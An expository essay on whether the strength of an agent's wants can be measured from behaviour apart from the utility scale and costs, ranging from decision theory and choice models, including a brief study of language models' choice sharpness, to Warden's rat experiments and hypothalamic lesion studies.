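# Goal strength: whether "how strongly a system wants something" can be measured apart from utility scale and cost

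## What is being asked when we ask how strongly a system wants something

Goal strength is how much a person, an animal or a machine wants something. People usually talk about it as a quantity. They say that a starved dog wants its dinner more than a fed one, or that one AI system sticks to its task more firmly than another. Economists, psychologists, biologists and AI researchers have all tried to measure goal strength, nearly always from behaviour, but they have measured several different things under that name.

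How long an animal keeps trying to get something doesn't by itself show how strongly it wants it. If a terrier pushes at a spring-loaded gate for ten minutes to reach a dish of meat, and a spaniel gives up on the same gate after two, the spaniel may want the meat less. It may also have a sore shoulder that makes each push hurt more, prefer to be with its owner in the next room, or be too light to have much chance of moving the gate.

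Suppose each dog keeps pushing as long as another minute is worth it. Let F be the value of the meat to the dog, p the chance that the gate gives way in the next minute, c the cost of that minute's pushing, and A the value of what the dog could get by spending the minute elsewhere. The dog pushes while pF is greater than c + A. As it tires, c rises, and it stops when c reaches pF − A. A small F, a fast-rising c, a large A or a small p will each make it stop early, so its stopping time alone doesn't show which is responsible. An experimenter can partly separate these causes, for example by weakening the spring or sending the owner out of the house. But multiplying F, c and A by ten would not change when the dog stops in any of these experiments.

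### Preferences, utilities and scales

Here, an agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when offered both. Choices are imperfect evidence even of this kind of preference. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, gives the example of someone who takes an apple instead of a banana because she thinks the banana is wax. Her choice doesn't show that she likes apples better than bananas.

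A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent's choices maximise their expected value, the average weighted by probability. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines each number as a measure of how much the agent wants the outcome, counting everything that motivates the agent, including duty, terror and appetite. It does not measure pleasure or welfare.

Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other ordinalists doubted that utility numbers meant anything. If a woman chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we learn the order of her preferences. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. By the 1930s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists Hicks and Allen wanted economics to use only the order.

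Gambles provide the way around the ordinalists' objection. The philosopher Frank Ramsey found the method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. We assign milk utility 0 and tea utility 1, both arbitrarily, then look for a lottery between them that the woman finds exactly as good as a guaranteed cup of coffee. If the lottery gives a one-in-five chance of tea, coffee has utility 0.2; if it gives an even chance, 0.5. To measure something she prefers to tea, we make it a prize in the lottery. If she is indifferent between guaranteed tea and an even chance of champagne or milk, champagne has utility 2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this procedure works for exactly those agents whose preferences meet a few conditions, one being that the preferences are never circular. They also proved that the resulting numbers are unique apart from the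 choice of zero and unit.

Changing the zero and unit of a utility function U replaces it with aU + b, where a > 0. This is called a positive affine transformation, and it leaves every choice between gambles unchanged. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same operation, with a = 1.8 and b = 32. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so it is meaningless to call a 20-degree day twice as hot as a 10-degree one. Ratios of differences do stay the same. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

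The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave these cases their usual names. He sorted scales, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts, by the transformations that lead from one legitimate set of numbers to another:

- On an ordinal scale any change that keeps the order will do.
- On an interval scale only a new zero and a new unit will do, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.
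- On a ratio scale only the unit is free. An arm four times as long as a pencil is so in inches and in centimetres.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities sit on an interval scale, so their zero point is arbitrary. Suppose a woman's utilities are 0 for milk, 0.2 for coffee and 1 for tea. Her preferences fix the step from milk to tea at five times the step from milk to coffee. But it doesn't follow that she wants tea five times as much as coffee, because that ratio depends on setting milk at zero.

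In statistics, a parameter is identified, roughly, if different values of it always produce different distributions of data. *A general theory of identification* (Bojinov, 2020) starts from this definition, and Dufour and Hsiao (2006) extend the idea to quantities computed from several parameters. Two versions of a model are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in any two observationally equivalent versions. If it is not identified, collecting more data of the same kind will not determine its value.

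### Rank and exchange rate

The "strength" of a want can mean at least five things: a goal's rank among the agent's other goals, an exchange rate, the sharpness of choice, persistence, or an absolute amount. People easily switch between these meanings, and the same behaviour can be good evidence for one and no evidence for another.

Rank is the least demanding sense of goal strength because it needs only an ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the usual account of desire strength, on which one desire outranks another if the agent would act on the first when it cannot satisfy both and all else is equal. But rank compares goals only within one agent. For example, both dogs may rank meat above everything else in the house, even though one of them leaves the gate after two minutes.

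An exchange rate is how much of one good, or how much effort, an agent gives up for a unit of another. Transport economists routinely estimate such rates because planners want to know what travellers would pay to save a minute. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, writes the utility of a trip as the fare times a weight on cost, plus the minutes times a weight on time. The exchange rate is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost. A traveller whose weights are −0.5 per pound and −0.1 per minute will pay 20 pence to save a minute, or £12 an hour. If both weights double, she still pays £12 an hour, because the factor of two cancels. *logitr* (2022), a paper on software for fitting these models, explains that the weights are relative and have no units, whereas willingness to pay is in units of currency. Hess points out that any attribute can be used in place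 of money, and for the dogs it would be minutes of pushing.

This makes exchange rates the most solid of the five meanings, but Hess's treatment of income shows a weakness. In one model, income changes only how much a pound matters, so richer travellers pay more for every minute saved even though a minute matters as much to them as to anyone else. In another, income changes how much the minutes matter, while a pound matters equally to everyone. The two models can give identical exchange rates for every traveller. A high exchange rate therefore doesn't show by itself whether a system values the good highly or the currency little. A dog that pushes for a long time to get meat may be fond of meat or may hardly mind pushing.

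The two models predict different choice probabilities, so a large enough survey could in principle show which fits better, but only if we assume that rich and poor travellers are equally erratic in their choices. If the amount of noise can also vary freely with income, the models' predictions no longer differ.

### Choice sharpness

Noise needs a rule of its own, because real choosers are inconsistent. Offer a dog meat and biscuit a hundred times and it will take the biscuit on some of them. The standard rule makes the chance of choosing A over B depend on the gap between their utilities:

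P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

Here β ≥ 0 is choice sharpness, meaning how reliably the chooser takes the option with the higher utility. At β = 0, both options are equally likely to be chosen. As β grows, the chooser takes the better option more often, and in the limit always. Economists call this the logit or Luce rule, while psychologists and neuroscientists call it softmax. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm observe in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that anyone who runs a logistic regression on choice data has assumed this rule, knowingly or not.

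Suppose the dog takes the meat 80% of the time. The odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or four to one. Under the rule the odds equal exp(β × gap), so

β × [U(meat) − U(biscuit)] = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

and that is all the 80% can settle. A gap of 1 with a β of 1.39 predicts it. So does a gap of 2 with a β of 0.69, or a gap of 100 with a β of 0.0139. A dog that cares enormously and chooses sloppily is the same, on this evidence, as a dog that cares mildly and chooses with care. Ten thousand more trials would fix the 1.39 to another decimal place and leave its two factors as free as before. In the terms of Dufour and Hsiao, the product is identified and the factors are not. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, states the general result: multiplying all utilities by some number is observationally equivalent to dividing sharpness by it. More elaborate models do not escape. In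 those that *Nested logit* (2026) covers, where options fall into groups and each group has its own scale factor, the analyst must still fix one scale by convention, however many levels of grouping there are.

Adding options does let us compare the gaps between them. If the same dog takes meat over carrot 95% of the time, β times that gap is ln 19, about 2.94. Provided β stayed the same across the two sets of trials, the gap between meat and carrot is 2.1 times the gap between meat and biscuit. This is interval-scale information, obtained without lotteries, and it depends on the dog choosing inconsistently. If the dog takes the meat every time, the fit keeps improving as β rises without limit, a difficulty Helzner also notes. There is then no best estimate, so this method cannot measure how much more the dog wants the meat.

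Helzner gives β a definite value by convention, setting the worst outcome in a study at utility 0 and the best at 1. The method can then be applied to real choices, including those of two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sorted insurance claims and bet on draws from urns. Helzner varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found support for a structured effect on sharpness in two of the four pairings of model and task.

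The convention sets every agent's best outcome at utility 1, so we can't use these numbers to argue that one agent wants its best outcome more than another does. For this reason, Helzner compares values of β only within a single design. When outcomes are uncertain, a change in what an agent believes can also offset a change in what it wants, as in the gate example, where a pessimistic spaniel looks much like an indifferent one. At realistic sample sizes, Helzner's choice data barely separate the two kinds of change.

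### Persistence

Persistence means continuing toward an end, or returning to it, after an obstacle, a disturbance or a cost. Its standing as a sign of goals owes much to William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James observed that iron filings move straight to a magnet, as Romeo does to Juliet, when nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo climbs a wall built between him and Juliet or finds another way round. Similarly, air bubbles rising in an upturned jar of water lodge against the glass, but a frog in the jar swims back down and explores until it gets out under the rim. James called this pattern "the fixed end, the varying means", and he took the pursuit of ends by chosen means as the mark of mind.

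Physiologists were already arguing this way about animals with very little brain left. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is cut off, the frog will often use the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes reasoned that a mere trigger mechanism would have kept moving the stump. James adds that the frog does sometimes keep moving the stump.

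James offered a test for whether an agent has an end at all, and turning it into a measure of how much the agent wants that end takes some care. Timing how long each one persists would rank the filings above Romeo and the terrier, because the filings never stop pressing. James was impressed by the change of route, but the ability to find new routes depends on cleverness and strong legs as much as on desire. A graded version of the test could measure how high a wall Romeo will climb, but that depends on the cost of climbing and on what else he could do with the evening, which are the same unknowns as in the case of the dogs at the gate.

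### Absolute strength

When people say that the terrier simply wants the meat more than the spaniel does, they often mean that it has a greater amount of wanting, which doesn't depend on its other goals, its costs or the unit chosen for utility. This differs from all the senses above. Choices determine the size of a utility gap, the seemingly natural candidate for this amount, only after someone has set the unit. They also don't show whether one unit of the terrier's utility equals one of the spaniel's.

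This does not show that no such amount exists. The ordinalists relied on positivism, which dismissed untestable statements as meaningless and which philosophers have since almost entirely abandoned. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* retains a milder demand, that a number in a theory must stand for some non-numerical fact about the thing measured. Temperature is an encouraging precedent. Its zero seemed as arbitrary as its unit until the nineteenth century, when physicists studying gases and heat engines found an absolute zero, which made ratios of temperatures meaningful. Absolute strength would similarly need the discovery of some fact about agents, other than which options they choose, that sets the zero and the unit in the same way for both dogs. Two candidates are the time a choice takes and activity in the brain.

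## An agent whose utilities are all multiplied by a thousand

Suppose Ada can have tea, water or nothing, and likes them in that order. We set U(nothing) = 0 and U(tea) = 1 and offer her gambles on tea. She is indifferent between water for sure and a gamble with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so U(water) = 0.6.

Multiplying all of Ada's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change her choices, although the larger numbers make her sound desperate for a drink. Getting nothing still has utility 0, while water now has 600 and tea has 1,000. If we offer her a 70% chance of tea in exchange for her water, she compares 700 with 600 instead of 0.7 with 0.6, and accepts. At 50% she compares 500 with 600 instead of 0.5 with 0.6, and refuses. This holds for every gamble, because the expected value of aU + b is a times the expected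 value of U, plus b. As long as a is positive, the same option has the higher expected utility.

Multiplying every utility by a thousand also preserves the ratios of utility differences, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves the ratios of temperature differences. Going from nothing to water is worth 1.5 times as much to Ada as going from water to tea, whether the two gaps are 0.6 and 0.4 or 600 and 400.

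Squaring the utilities would change what we expect Ada to do. The squares of 0, 0.6 and 1 are 0, 0.36 and 1. The order is the same, but someone with those utilities would swap her water for a 50% chance of tea, and Ada won't. We could avoid this by scoring every gamble by the square of its expected utility. A 60% chance of tea then scores 0.36, the same as water, and Ada again always picks the higher score. But a gamble's score is no longer the average of its prizes' scores. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, therefore call utilities of this kind "relatively cardinal". They are unique up to the choice of zero and unit only once we have decided to represent preferences by expected utility.

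Real people are harder to measure than Ada. If the experimenter can't assume that subjects believe the stated odds, the method needs a chance event that subjects consider exactly as likely as not and don't care about for its own sake. In the 1950s the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel looked for one. According to Baccelli and Mongin, their subjects seemed to care whether a fair coin landed heads or tails, and whether a die came up odd or even. The experimenters eventually engraved the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on the faces of a die and played for a few cents. They derived some utility functions, but couldn't determine from the data whether people maximise expected utility.

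### Twelve steps for a cup of tea

We can also measure Ada's wants by what she will do for them. Suppose the tea is upstairs and she will climb at most 12 steps to get it. If each step has a cost of c for her, and having tea instead of nothing is worth V, then V is about 12c. A value of 12 and a cost of 1 per step fit her behaviour, but so do a value of 1,200 and a cost of 100. We can therefore infer only the ratio V/c from her climb, not V or c separately.

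More goals give us more ratios. Say Ada will climb 30 steps for dinner, 12 for tea and 6 for water. Measured from having nothing, dinner is then worth 2.5 times as much to her as tea, and tea twice as much as water. But each new goal adds one equation and one unknown. Three goals give us three equations of the form V = nc, where V is the goal's value, n is the number of steps and c is the cost of a step. That leaves four unknowns, the three values and c. However many goals we add, we can multiply every value and the cost of a step by 1,000 and all the equations will still hold.

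Ada's other goals help us interpret a change in her behavior. Suppose that tomorrow she climbs 24 steps for tea instead of 12. Either tea has become twice as valuable to her or climbing has become half as costly. If she still stops at 30 steps for dinner and 6 for water, the natural explanation is that she likes tea more. If those limits have doubled too, we can say that climbing has become easier for her or that she now wants everything twice as much. On this evidence, those are the same claim in different units, because a value of 24 with a cost of 1 and a value of 12 with a cost of 0.5 both have a ratio of 24.

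A second kind of cost, such as queueing, can sometimes help distinguish stronger goals from lower costs. If Ada climbs twice as far as before but queues no longer than before, the cost of climbing has fallen for her relative to everything else. If she also queues twice as long, we still can't tell whether all her goals have doubled or all her costs have halved.

Using effort as a measure also requires Ada to rank amounts of climbing in the same way whatever she is climbing for, a condition known as separability. To treat steps as equal units, we also need each step to be equally burdensome to her. These conditions could easily fail. Carrying a full cup of hot tea downstairs is harder than carrying a bottle of water, so a step for tea may not represent the same amount of effort as a step for water, and 12 steps for one may not be twice the effort of 6 for the other.

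### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

Measured in steps, water is worth half as much to Ada as tea, but her gambles put it at 0.6. Perhaps her second six steps took less effort than her first six, though climbing usually gets harder as people tire. More likely, she dislikes gambling, so she keeps the certain water until the chance of tea is a little higher than her liking for water would justify.

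Economists argued about this problem for years after von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem. Suppose someone prefers a coin flip between w and z to a coin flip between y and x. Then

½U(w) + ½U(z) > ½U(y) + ½U(x)

which rearranges to

U(w) − U(x) > U(y) − U(z).

Many economists concluded that she prefers w to x by more than she prefers y to z, and thought that gambles had given them a measure of how strongly people prefer things.

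In Ada's case, w and z are both water, y is tea and x is nothing. She prefers water for sure to a coin flip between tea and nothing, so by this argument water improves on nothing by more than tea improves on water. But a person for whom the two improvements were equal would make the same choice if she disliked risk. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa argued against the coin-flip argument in 1957. As Baccelli and Mongin explain it, the axioms behind expected utility cover only which gambles a person prefers, not how much more she prefers one thing to another. We can learn about her attitude to risk from the resulting utility differences, but we need further axioms to treat them as strengths of preference. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, worked out exactly when utilities derived from gambles match measures of preference strength, apart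 from the choice of zero and unit.

This defeats the coin-flip argument, but it leaves open whether we can measure strength of preference in some other way. Dyer and Sarin thought that people plainly do have feelings about how much they prefer things, and proposed representing these feelings with a separate function, the "measurable value function". *Relative Risk Aversion* defines a person's attitude to risk by comparing this function with the utility function derived from their choices between gambles. An experiment that measured both functions in 29 cases found that they were the same in only three.

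Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, have recently made the same separation inside expected utility theory. They write U as g(f), where f is the value of a thing when no risk is involved, in units of some "yardstick" good, and g is the attitude to risk itself. Steps spared can serve as Ada's yardstick if she trades them for drinks at the same rate however many she has already climbed. Then f(tea) = 12 and f(water) = 6. Suppose also that the steps she has already climbed don't affect how she ranks gambles on drinks. Alaoui and Penta prove that g must then be either a straight line or

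g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / α

where the single number α is positive if she dislikes risk. For Ada, α comes to about 0.068 per step, which makes g(6)/g(12) equal to 0.6, as her gambles require. Someone indifferent to risk who would climb 7.2 steps for water, if steps came in fractions, would gamble on drinks exactly as Ada does.

The two influences can be separated with a good enough yardstick. But f(tea) is an exchange rate under ideal conditions, so its value depends on the unit. It is 12 when measured in steps, and might have been £3 if we had used money.

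Baccelli (2023) points out in *Ordinal utility differences* that a ranking alone, without a yardstick or a gamble, settles some comparisons of preference strength. If Ada ranks tea over water over nothing, the gap between tea and nothing must be at least as large as the gap between tea and water, because the first gap includes the second. The ranking doesn't settle how the gap between tea and water compares with the adjacent gap between water and nothing. Baccelli also counts any change for the better as ahead of any change for the worse. Even with this rule, a third of the possible strict rankings of four options a, b, c and d leave open whether going from b to a is ahead of going from d to c.

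Suppes and Muriel Winet suggested in 1955 that we could settle the remaining comparisons by offering people swaps. In their example, a housewife has a toaster and a waxer, and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, we conclude that her preference for the waffle iron over the toaster is stronger than her preference for the blender over the waxer. They also proposed asking how much she would pay, or how hard she would work, for each swap. The swaps involve no chance, so her attitude to risk can't affect the answer.

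Baccelli and Mongin defend this method against the usual view in economics that choices reveal only an ordering. They think choices between swaps are real choices, and that they concern preference differences. Some comparisons are between two changes for the worse, neither of which anyone would choose voluntarily. They reply that experimenters routinely tell subjects what to do, and that we can infer these comparisons from comparisons between improvements anyway. If gaining the waffle iron is the bigger improvement, losing it again is the bigger loss. They admit that subjects would need some material reason to answer truthfully, but doubt that this is a worse problem here than in ordinary experiments on gambles.

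The swaps have a weakness like the one in the coin flips. The housewife ends up with either a waffle iron and a waxer or a toaster and a blender, so she is choosing between pairs of appliances. Her choice is evidence about the gaps only if the value of a pair is the sum of the values of its parts, which it isn't if she wants a blender mainly to mix batter for the waffle iron. Experiments could check for this, but in 1965 Luce and Suppes knew of none that had tried to measure utility differences by these methods.

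Suppes also hoped to measure preference differences by how often people choose one thing over another, using the noisy-choice rule or something like it. Leonard Savage gave him a difficult example, in which a boy wavers between a pony and a plain bicycle, slightly favouring the pony. The boy also wavers between the pony and a fancier bicycle, slightly favouring the bicycle, but he always takes the fancier bicycle over the plain one. If choice frequencies measured gaps in preference, two small gaps would have to add up to a large one. Luce and Suppes conceded that they couldn't fully answer this. The example is a reason to be cautious about using inconsistent choices to compare gaps, even when the simple formula fits well.

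The dispute has limited bearing on goal strength. Even if Suppes was right that swaps reveal true preference differences, multiplying all those differences by 1,000 would leave every comparison between them unchanged.

### A natural zero

So far "nothing" has had utility 0 only because we put it there. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a less arbitrary place for the zero in the 1960s. In Jeffrey's theory, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents it, utilities belong to propositions, such as "Ada gets tea". If two propositions can't both be true, the utility of "one or the other" is the average of their utilities, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them is true. Applied to tea and no tea, this gives

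U(tea or no tea) = P(tea) × U(tea) + P(no tea) × U(no tea).

"Tea or no tea" is bound to be true, so Ada has no reason to hope for it or dread it. Its utility is therefore a natural neutral point, which we can set to 0 by convention. Anything she would like to be true then has a positive utility, and anything she would like to be false has a negative one. If she is indifferent between a proposition p and its negation, both have utility 0.

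With the neutral point set at 0, we can say that Ada wants tea and her brother wants not to have it. This compares two people, but only by the sign of their utilities. We can also use ratios within one person, such as Ada wanting tea three times as much as a biscuit. We can no longer add 50 to all her utilities, because that would move the neutral point, but we can still multiply them by 1,000, which leaves it at 0.

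The zero also moves with Ada's beliefs. Say the gap between tea and no tea is 4 units. If she thinks tea is 25% likely, the formula gives tea a utility of +3 and no tea −1. If she then hears the kettle and thinks tea is 75% likely, tea falls to +1 and no tea to −3, though she would give up exactly as much for tea as before. Tea's utility falls because Jeffrey's zero is the line between good news and bad news, and tea is less good news when she already expects it. The number therefore depends partly on how surprised she would be to get tea, which isn't what most people mean when they ask how strongly someone wants something.

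### Two people who want the same brownie

Pruss (2025), in *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, imagines two people who both prefer a brownie to ice cream, in a world with no other outcomes. Offered two gambles, each will always take the one with the better chance of a brownie. One of them may prefer the brownie by a lot and the other by a little, but their choices would be the same either way. If there is one brownie and one serving of ice cream, we can't use their choices to work out who wants the brownie more and should get it.

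Having more outcomes doesn't help either. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, shows why with an example. If walking has utility 5 for Ann and 3 for Bob, Ann seems to want to walk more than Bob does. But adding 10 to all of Bob's utilities changes none of his choices, and it makes Bob seem to want to walk more than Ann does.

One common remedy is to put everybody on the same scale. Range normalisation, the convention that Helzner uses, sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Variance normalisation stretches or shrinks each person's utilities until they have the same spread, usually a standard deviation of 1. Suppose we measure two people, Ben and Cara, by the number of steps they will climb:

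| | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 10 | 0 |
| Tea | 10 | 12 |
| Soup | 10 | 20 |
| Dinner | 20 | 20 |
| Gap between tea and nothing, as a share of the range | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Gap between tea and nothing, in standard deviations | 1.58 | 1.34 |

Cara wants tea more than Ben does if we normalise by range, but less if we normalise by variance. The comparison also depends on which options we include, even when neither person's feelings about tea change. If we remove soup, variance normalisation gives an exact tie at 1.41 each. If we keep soup but remove dinner, range normalisation gives Ben 1.00 and Cara 0.60, so Ben now wants tea more.

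Range normalisation assumes that getting your best outcome instead of your worst matters equally to everyone. Variance normalisation assumes that everyone cares equally about the listed outcomes, taken together. These may be fair rules for dividing up food or counting votes, but they don't measure how strongly someone wants something, because they give the same numbers to Ada and to an Ada whose utilities are all multiplied by a thousand, whether or not the two want things equally strongly.

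We could compare steps directly without normalising, which would put Cara ahead by 12 to 10, but this assumes that a step is equally burdensome for both of them.

Among people, a shared need may be a better reference point. Suppose any two people want water about equally after a day without it. If Ben wants a bed for the night twice as much as he wants that water, and Cara wants one four times as much, then Cara wants a bed about twice as much as Ben does. With the zeros already settled, this one assumed equality fixes the unit for both. The assumption is reasonable for two humans, whose bodies and brains are much alike. It is less safe for a human and a dog, and it doesn't apply to a computer program, which doesn't get thirsty.

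### Anchoring desire in feeling

Williams thinks that comparisons of utility between people are real, but that choices don't provide enough information to support them. In the example used to argue this, Ann starts the week hating walking and hating running slightly less. Her mood darkens until she hates nearly everything else about as much. Her counterpart, Ann*, starts the week loving both activities, running more than walking, and her mood brightens until she loves nearly everything else too. By Friday, their utilities form the same pattern, except that all of Ann*'s are higher. Both would rather run than watch television, even though Ann dislikes both activities and Ann* enjoys them.

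Under range normalisation, the two women have equally strong desires to run, which Williams thinks is simply wrong. Jeffrey's zero doesn't distinguish them either, since running is equally good news to both if they have the same expectations.

Ann and Ann* would still give different answers if we asked whether life had got worse. So Williams adds two men, Bob and Bob*, who have always been the way Ann and Ann* are on Friday. These two would plausibly make the same choices in every situation. If Bob*'s desire to run is nevertheless stronger than Bob's, something other than their choices must make it so.

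Williams had already defended radical interpretation, the theory that a person's beliefs and desires are whatever would make the best rational sense of how she is disposed to act, given her evidence. Where several sets of desires fit equally well, we should attribute the more reasonable one. It would be unreasonable for someone to prefer brown bread as strongly as she prefers a warm room to torture, so we shouldn't attribute such desires to her if we can avoid it. This can fix a unit and a zero for the utility scale. But Bob and Bob* have the same evidence and the same reasons to want things, so the theory assigns them the same desires.

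The new proposal also counts feelings as evidence. Bob finds his life unpleasant, while Bob* finds his delightful. Williams adds a rule of rationality that a pleasant or unpleasant feeling about something you believe should match, in sign and strength, how much you want that thing for its own sake. If we attributed Bob's desires to Bob*, Bob* would be irrational, because his pleasure would be far out of proportion to them. The best interpretation therefore gives Bob* stronger desires.

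Under the rule, a mismatch between desire and pleasure is a fault, but the rule doesn't specify which should change. The philosopher Adam Pautz had suggested more simply that pleasure in a thing is itself a reason to want it. Williams objects that people often wince at honest criticism of their work while wanting to hear it, and that they should keep wanting it and try to relax about it.

This would give wanting a zero and a unit, and it gives the right result for Bob and Bob*, but it relies on Williams's large assumption that everyone's feelings lie in one common space, with pleasantness and arousal as dimensions, much as we might assume that everyone's colour experiences do. If they do, there is a fact about whether Bob's displeasure is as strong as Ann's. Anyone who doubts that we can compare two people's desires will probably also doubt that we can compare their pleasures. The matching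 rule also assumes that feelings and desires share a scale, so that a feeling of strength 5 goes with a desire of strength 5.

How strongly people feel about something often doesn't match how much they want it. Someone may spend years campaigning against climate change and still get angrier at a person who pushes into a queue. Williams calls this mismatch a form of irrationality. That may be right, but such a person's feelings are still a poor guide to how much they want each thing.

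The proposal is even less helpful for systems whose feelings are unknown. If a system has no feelings, it can't break the matching rule, so the rule can't help us choose between units. We would have to rely on what the system has reason to want, and two unfeeling systems with the same choices, evidence and reasons would automatically count as wanting things equally strongly. If a system may have feelings but we can't tell how strong they are, we can't tell how strong its desires are either.

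Looking for signs of feeling in behaviour would also give us only ratios within one system. Williams holds that pleasure and displeasure steer much of what we do without our deciding to, as when a writer who meant to save her chocolate absent-mindedly eats another piece. An experimenter could look for this kind of steering in a spaniel or a language model, but she would see only which activities each one favours over others, and by how much. To compare the spaniel with the model, she would have to assume that the same amount of steering goes with the same amount of feeling in both.

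## Rats that ate more but worked less for food

In the 1920s, psychologists at Columbia University measured how much rats wanted things by how many electric shocks they would take to reach them. Warden collected the results in *Animal Motivation* (1931). Each rat started in a small compartment and had to cross a ten-inch tunnel with an electrified floor to reach food, water, another rat or its own litter. The psychologists took the number of crossings as the strength of the rat's "drive", meaning its tendency to move toward or away from a particular kind of thing.

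Earlier experimenters had also used shocks, but with less control over how much current reached the animal. Skin resistance varies from rat to rat and from moment to moment. At 28 volts, with little other resistance in the circuit, a rise in skin resistance from 100 to 5,000 ohms would cut the current by 96%. The Columbia group used 475 volts and put about ten million ohms in the circuit, so the rat's skin resistance had almost no effect on the current, and every rat got 0.047 milliamperes.

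Before each test, the rat crossed four times without a shock and once with one, so it knew what was at the other end and what crossing involved. The test lasted 20 minutes. After every crossing, the rat got a nibble of food, a lick at a water bottle or a few seconds with the other rat, and then the experimenter carried it back to the start.

| Drive | Condition | Rats | Average crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
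| Maternal | Litter less than a day old | 10 | 22.4 |
| Thirst | One day without water | 20 | 20.4 |
| Hunger | Three days without food | 20 | 18.2 |
| Sex | Males one day after mating, females in heat | 41 | 13.8 |
| Exploratory | A box of passages, wood shavings and blocks | 20 | 6.0 |

Warden ranked the drives in this order. The lower end of the ranking is fairly reliable, but the upper end isn't. By Warden's own statistics, there was a 70% chance that the difference between mothers and thirsty rats was real, and a 76% chance that the difference between thirsty and hungry rats was. Some crossings also had nothing to do with need, since rats with all the water they wanted still crossed 4.1 times for water, and well-fed rats crossed 2.4 times for food. If we subtract these, thirst leads hunger by only 16.3 crossings to 15.8.

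A change in procedure could also move a drive down the list. The mothers gave birth in a small cage that the experimenters then attached to the apparatus, so the litter stayed in its nest. When the experimenters moved the litter to an unfamiliar compartment, mothers averaged 11.6 crossings, fewer than the rats in the sex groups. Warden thought the move disturbed normal mothering and used the higher figure. We can't tell from the counts whether mothers cared half as much for a litter that someone had moved or whether something else, such as curiosity about the new surroundings, kept them from crossing.

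### Equal currents and equal pain

The Columbia group could give every rat the same current, but the ranking is valid only if the shock is equally unpleasant for all of them. Suppose a sip has a value of 10 to a thirsty rat, a nibble has a value of 9 to a hungry one, and the shock has a cost of 5 for each. The ratio of value to cost is 2 for the thirsty rat and 1.8 for the hungry one. If three days without food make the hungry rat's feet less sensitive, so that the shock's cost falls to 4, its ratio rises to 2.25. Hunger now ranks above thirst, although neither the sip nor the nibble has changed in value. Crossings, like Ada's steps, measure only the ratio of value to cost. Warden and a colleague, H. W. Nissen, acknowledged that the pull of the food and the deterrent effect of the shock were very hard to evaluate separately.

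The sizes of the counts are even less informative than their order, because they depend on the strength of the current. In one experiment, hungry rats crossed 24.0 times with the current off, and a similar group crossed 11.4 times with it on. In another, four hungry rats averaged 15.2 crossings at the standard current. When the experimenters raised it by about 15%, to 0.054 milliamperes, none of the four crossed at all, even after eight or more further tests. So we can't conclude from 18.2 and 6.0 crossings that a hungry rat wants food three times as much as a comfortable rat wants to explore. The order of the drives might also change at a slightly different current.

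Longer deprivation eventually lowered the counts too. Rats crossed 20.4 times after one day without water, 16.0 after two, 13.6 after four and 7.2 after six. The six-day count is about the same as for rats that lacked nothing and crossed only to explore a box. It is far more likely that the thirsty rats were too weak to keep crossing than that they wanted water so little. Warden therefore compared the highest count for each drive. But the highest count comes when growing weakness starts to outweigh growing need, and the need may keep rising for days after that.

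Warden had also hoped to measure persistence, or how evenly a rat spread its crossings over the 20 minutes, separately from strength. The 20 explorers made 48 of their 120 crossings in the first five minutes and 20 in the last five, presumably because the box was no longer new. Females in heat crossed more as the test went on. Warden couldn't say what these patterns meant for the strength of a drive, and came to doubt that persistence could be separated from strength in this way.

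### Fat rats at the lever

By 1950, physiologists knew that a rat with damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus, a small area near the base of the brain, overeats until it is obese. The psychologist Neal Miller and his colleagues Bailey and Stevenson expected such a rat to act like a very hungry one and work harder than normal for its food. The damaged rats did eat more than normal rats from an open dish. But they pressed a lever for food less, and they ate less when they had to lift a weighted lid to reach the dish. Smaller amounts of bitter quinine also put them off their food.

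Kennedy reported a similar result in the same year without making the rats work for food. According to *Choice of diets of differing caloric density by normal and hyperphagic rats*, normal rats eat more when their food is diluted with clay or cellulose, which keeps their calories constant up to a dilution of between 30% and 50%. Kennedy's rats with hypothalamic damage ate less of the diluted food.

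These results rule out the idea that hunger is a single quantity H, with both the amount a rat eats from an open dish and the number of times it presses a lever for food rising with H. The damaged rats ate more than normal rats but pressed less, so their H would have to be both higher and lower than a normal rat's. This contradiction holds whatever the shapes of the two curves relating H to eating and pressing, as long as both curves always rise and are the same for all the rats.

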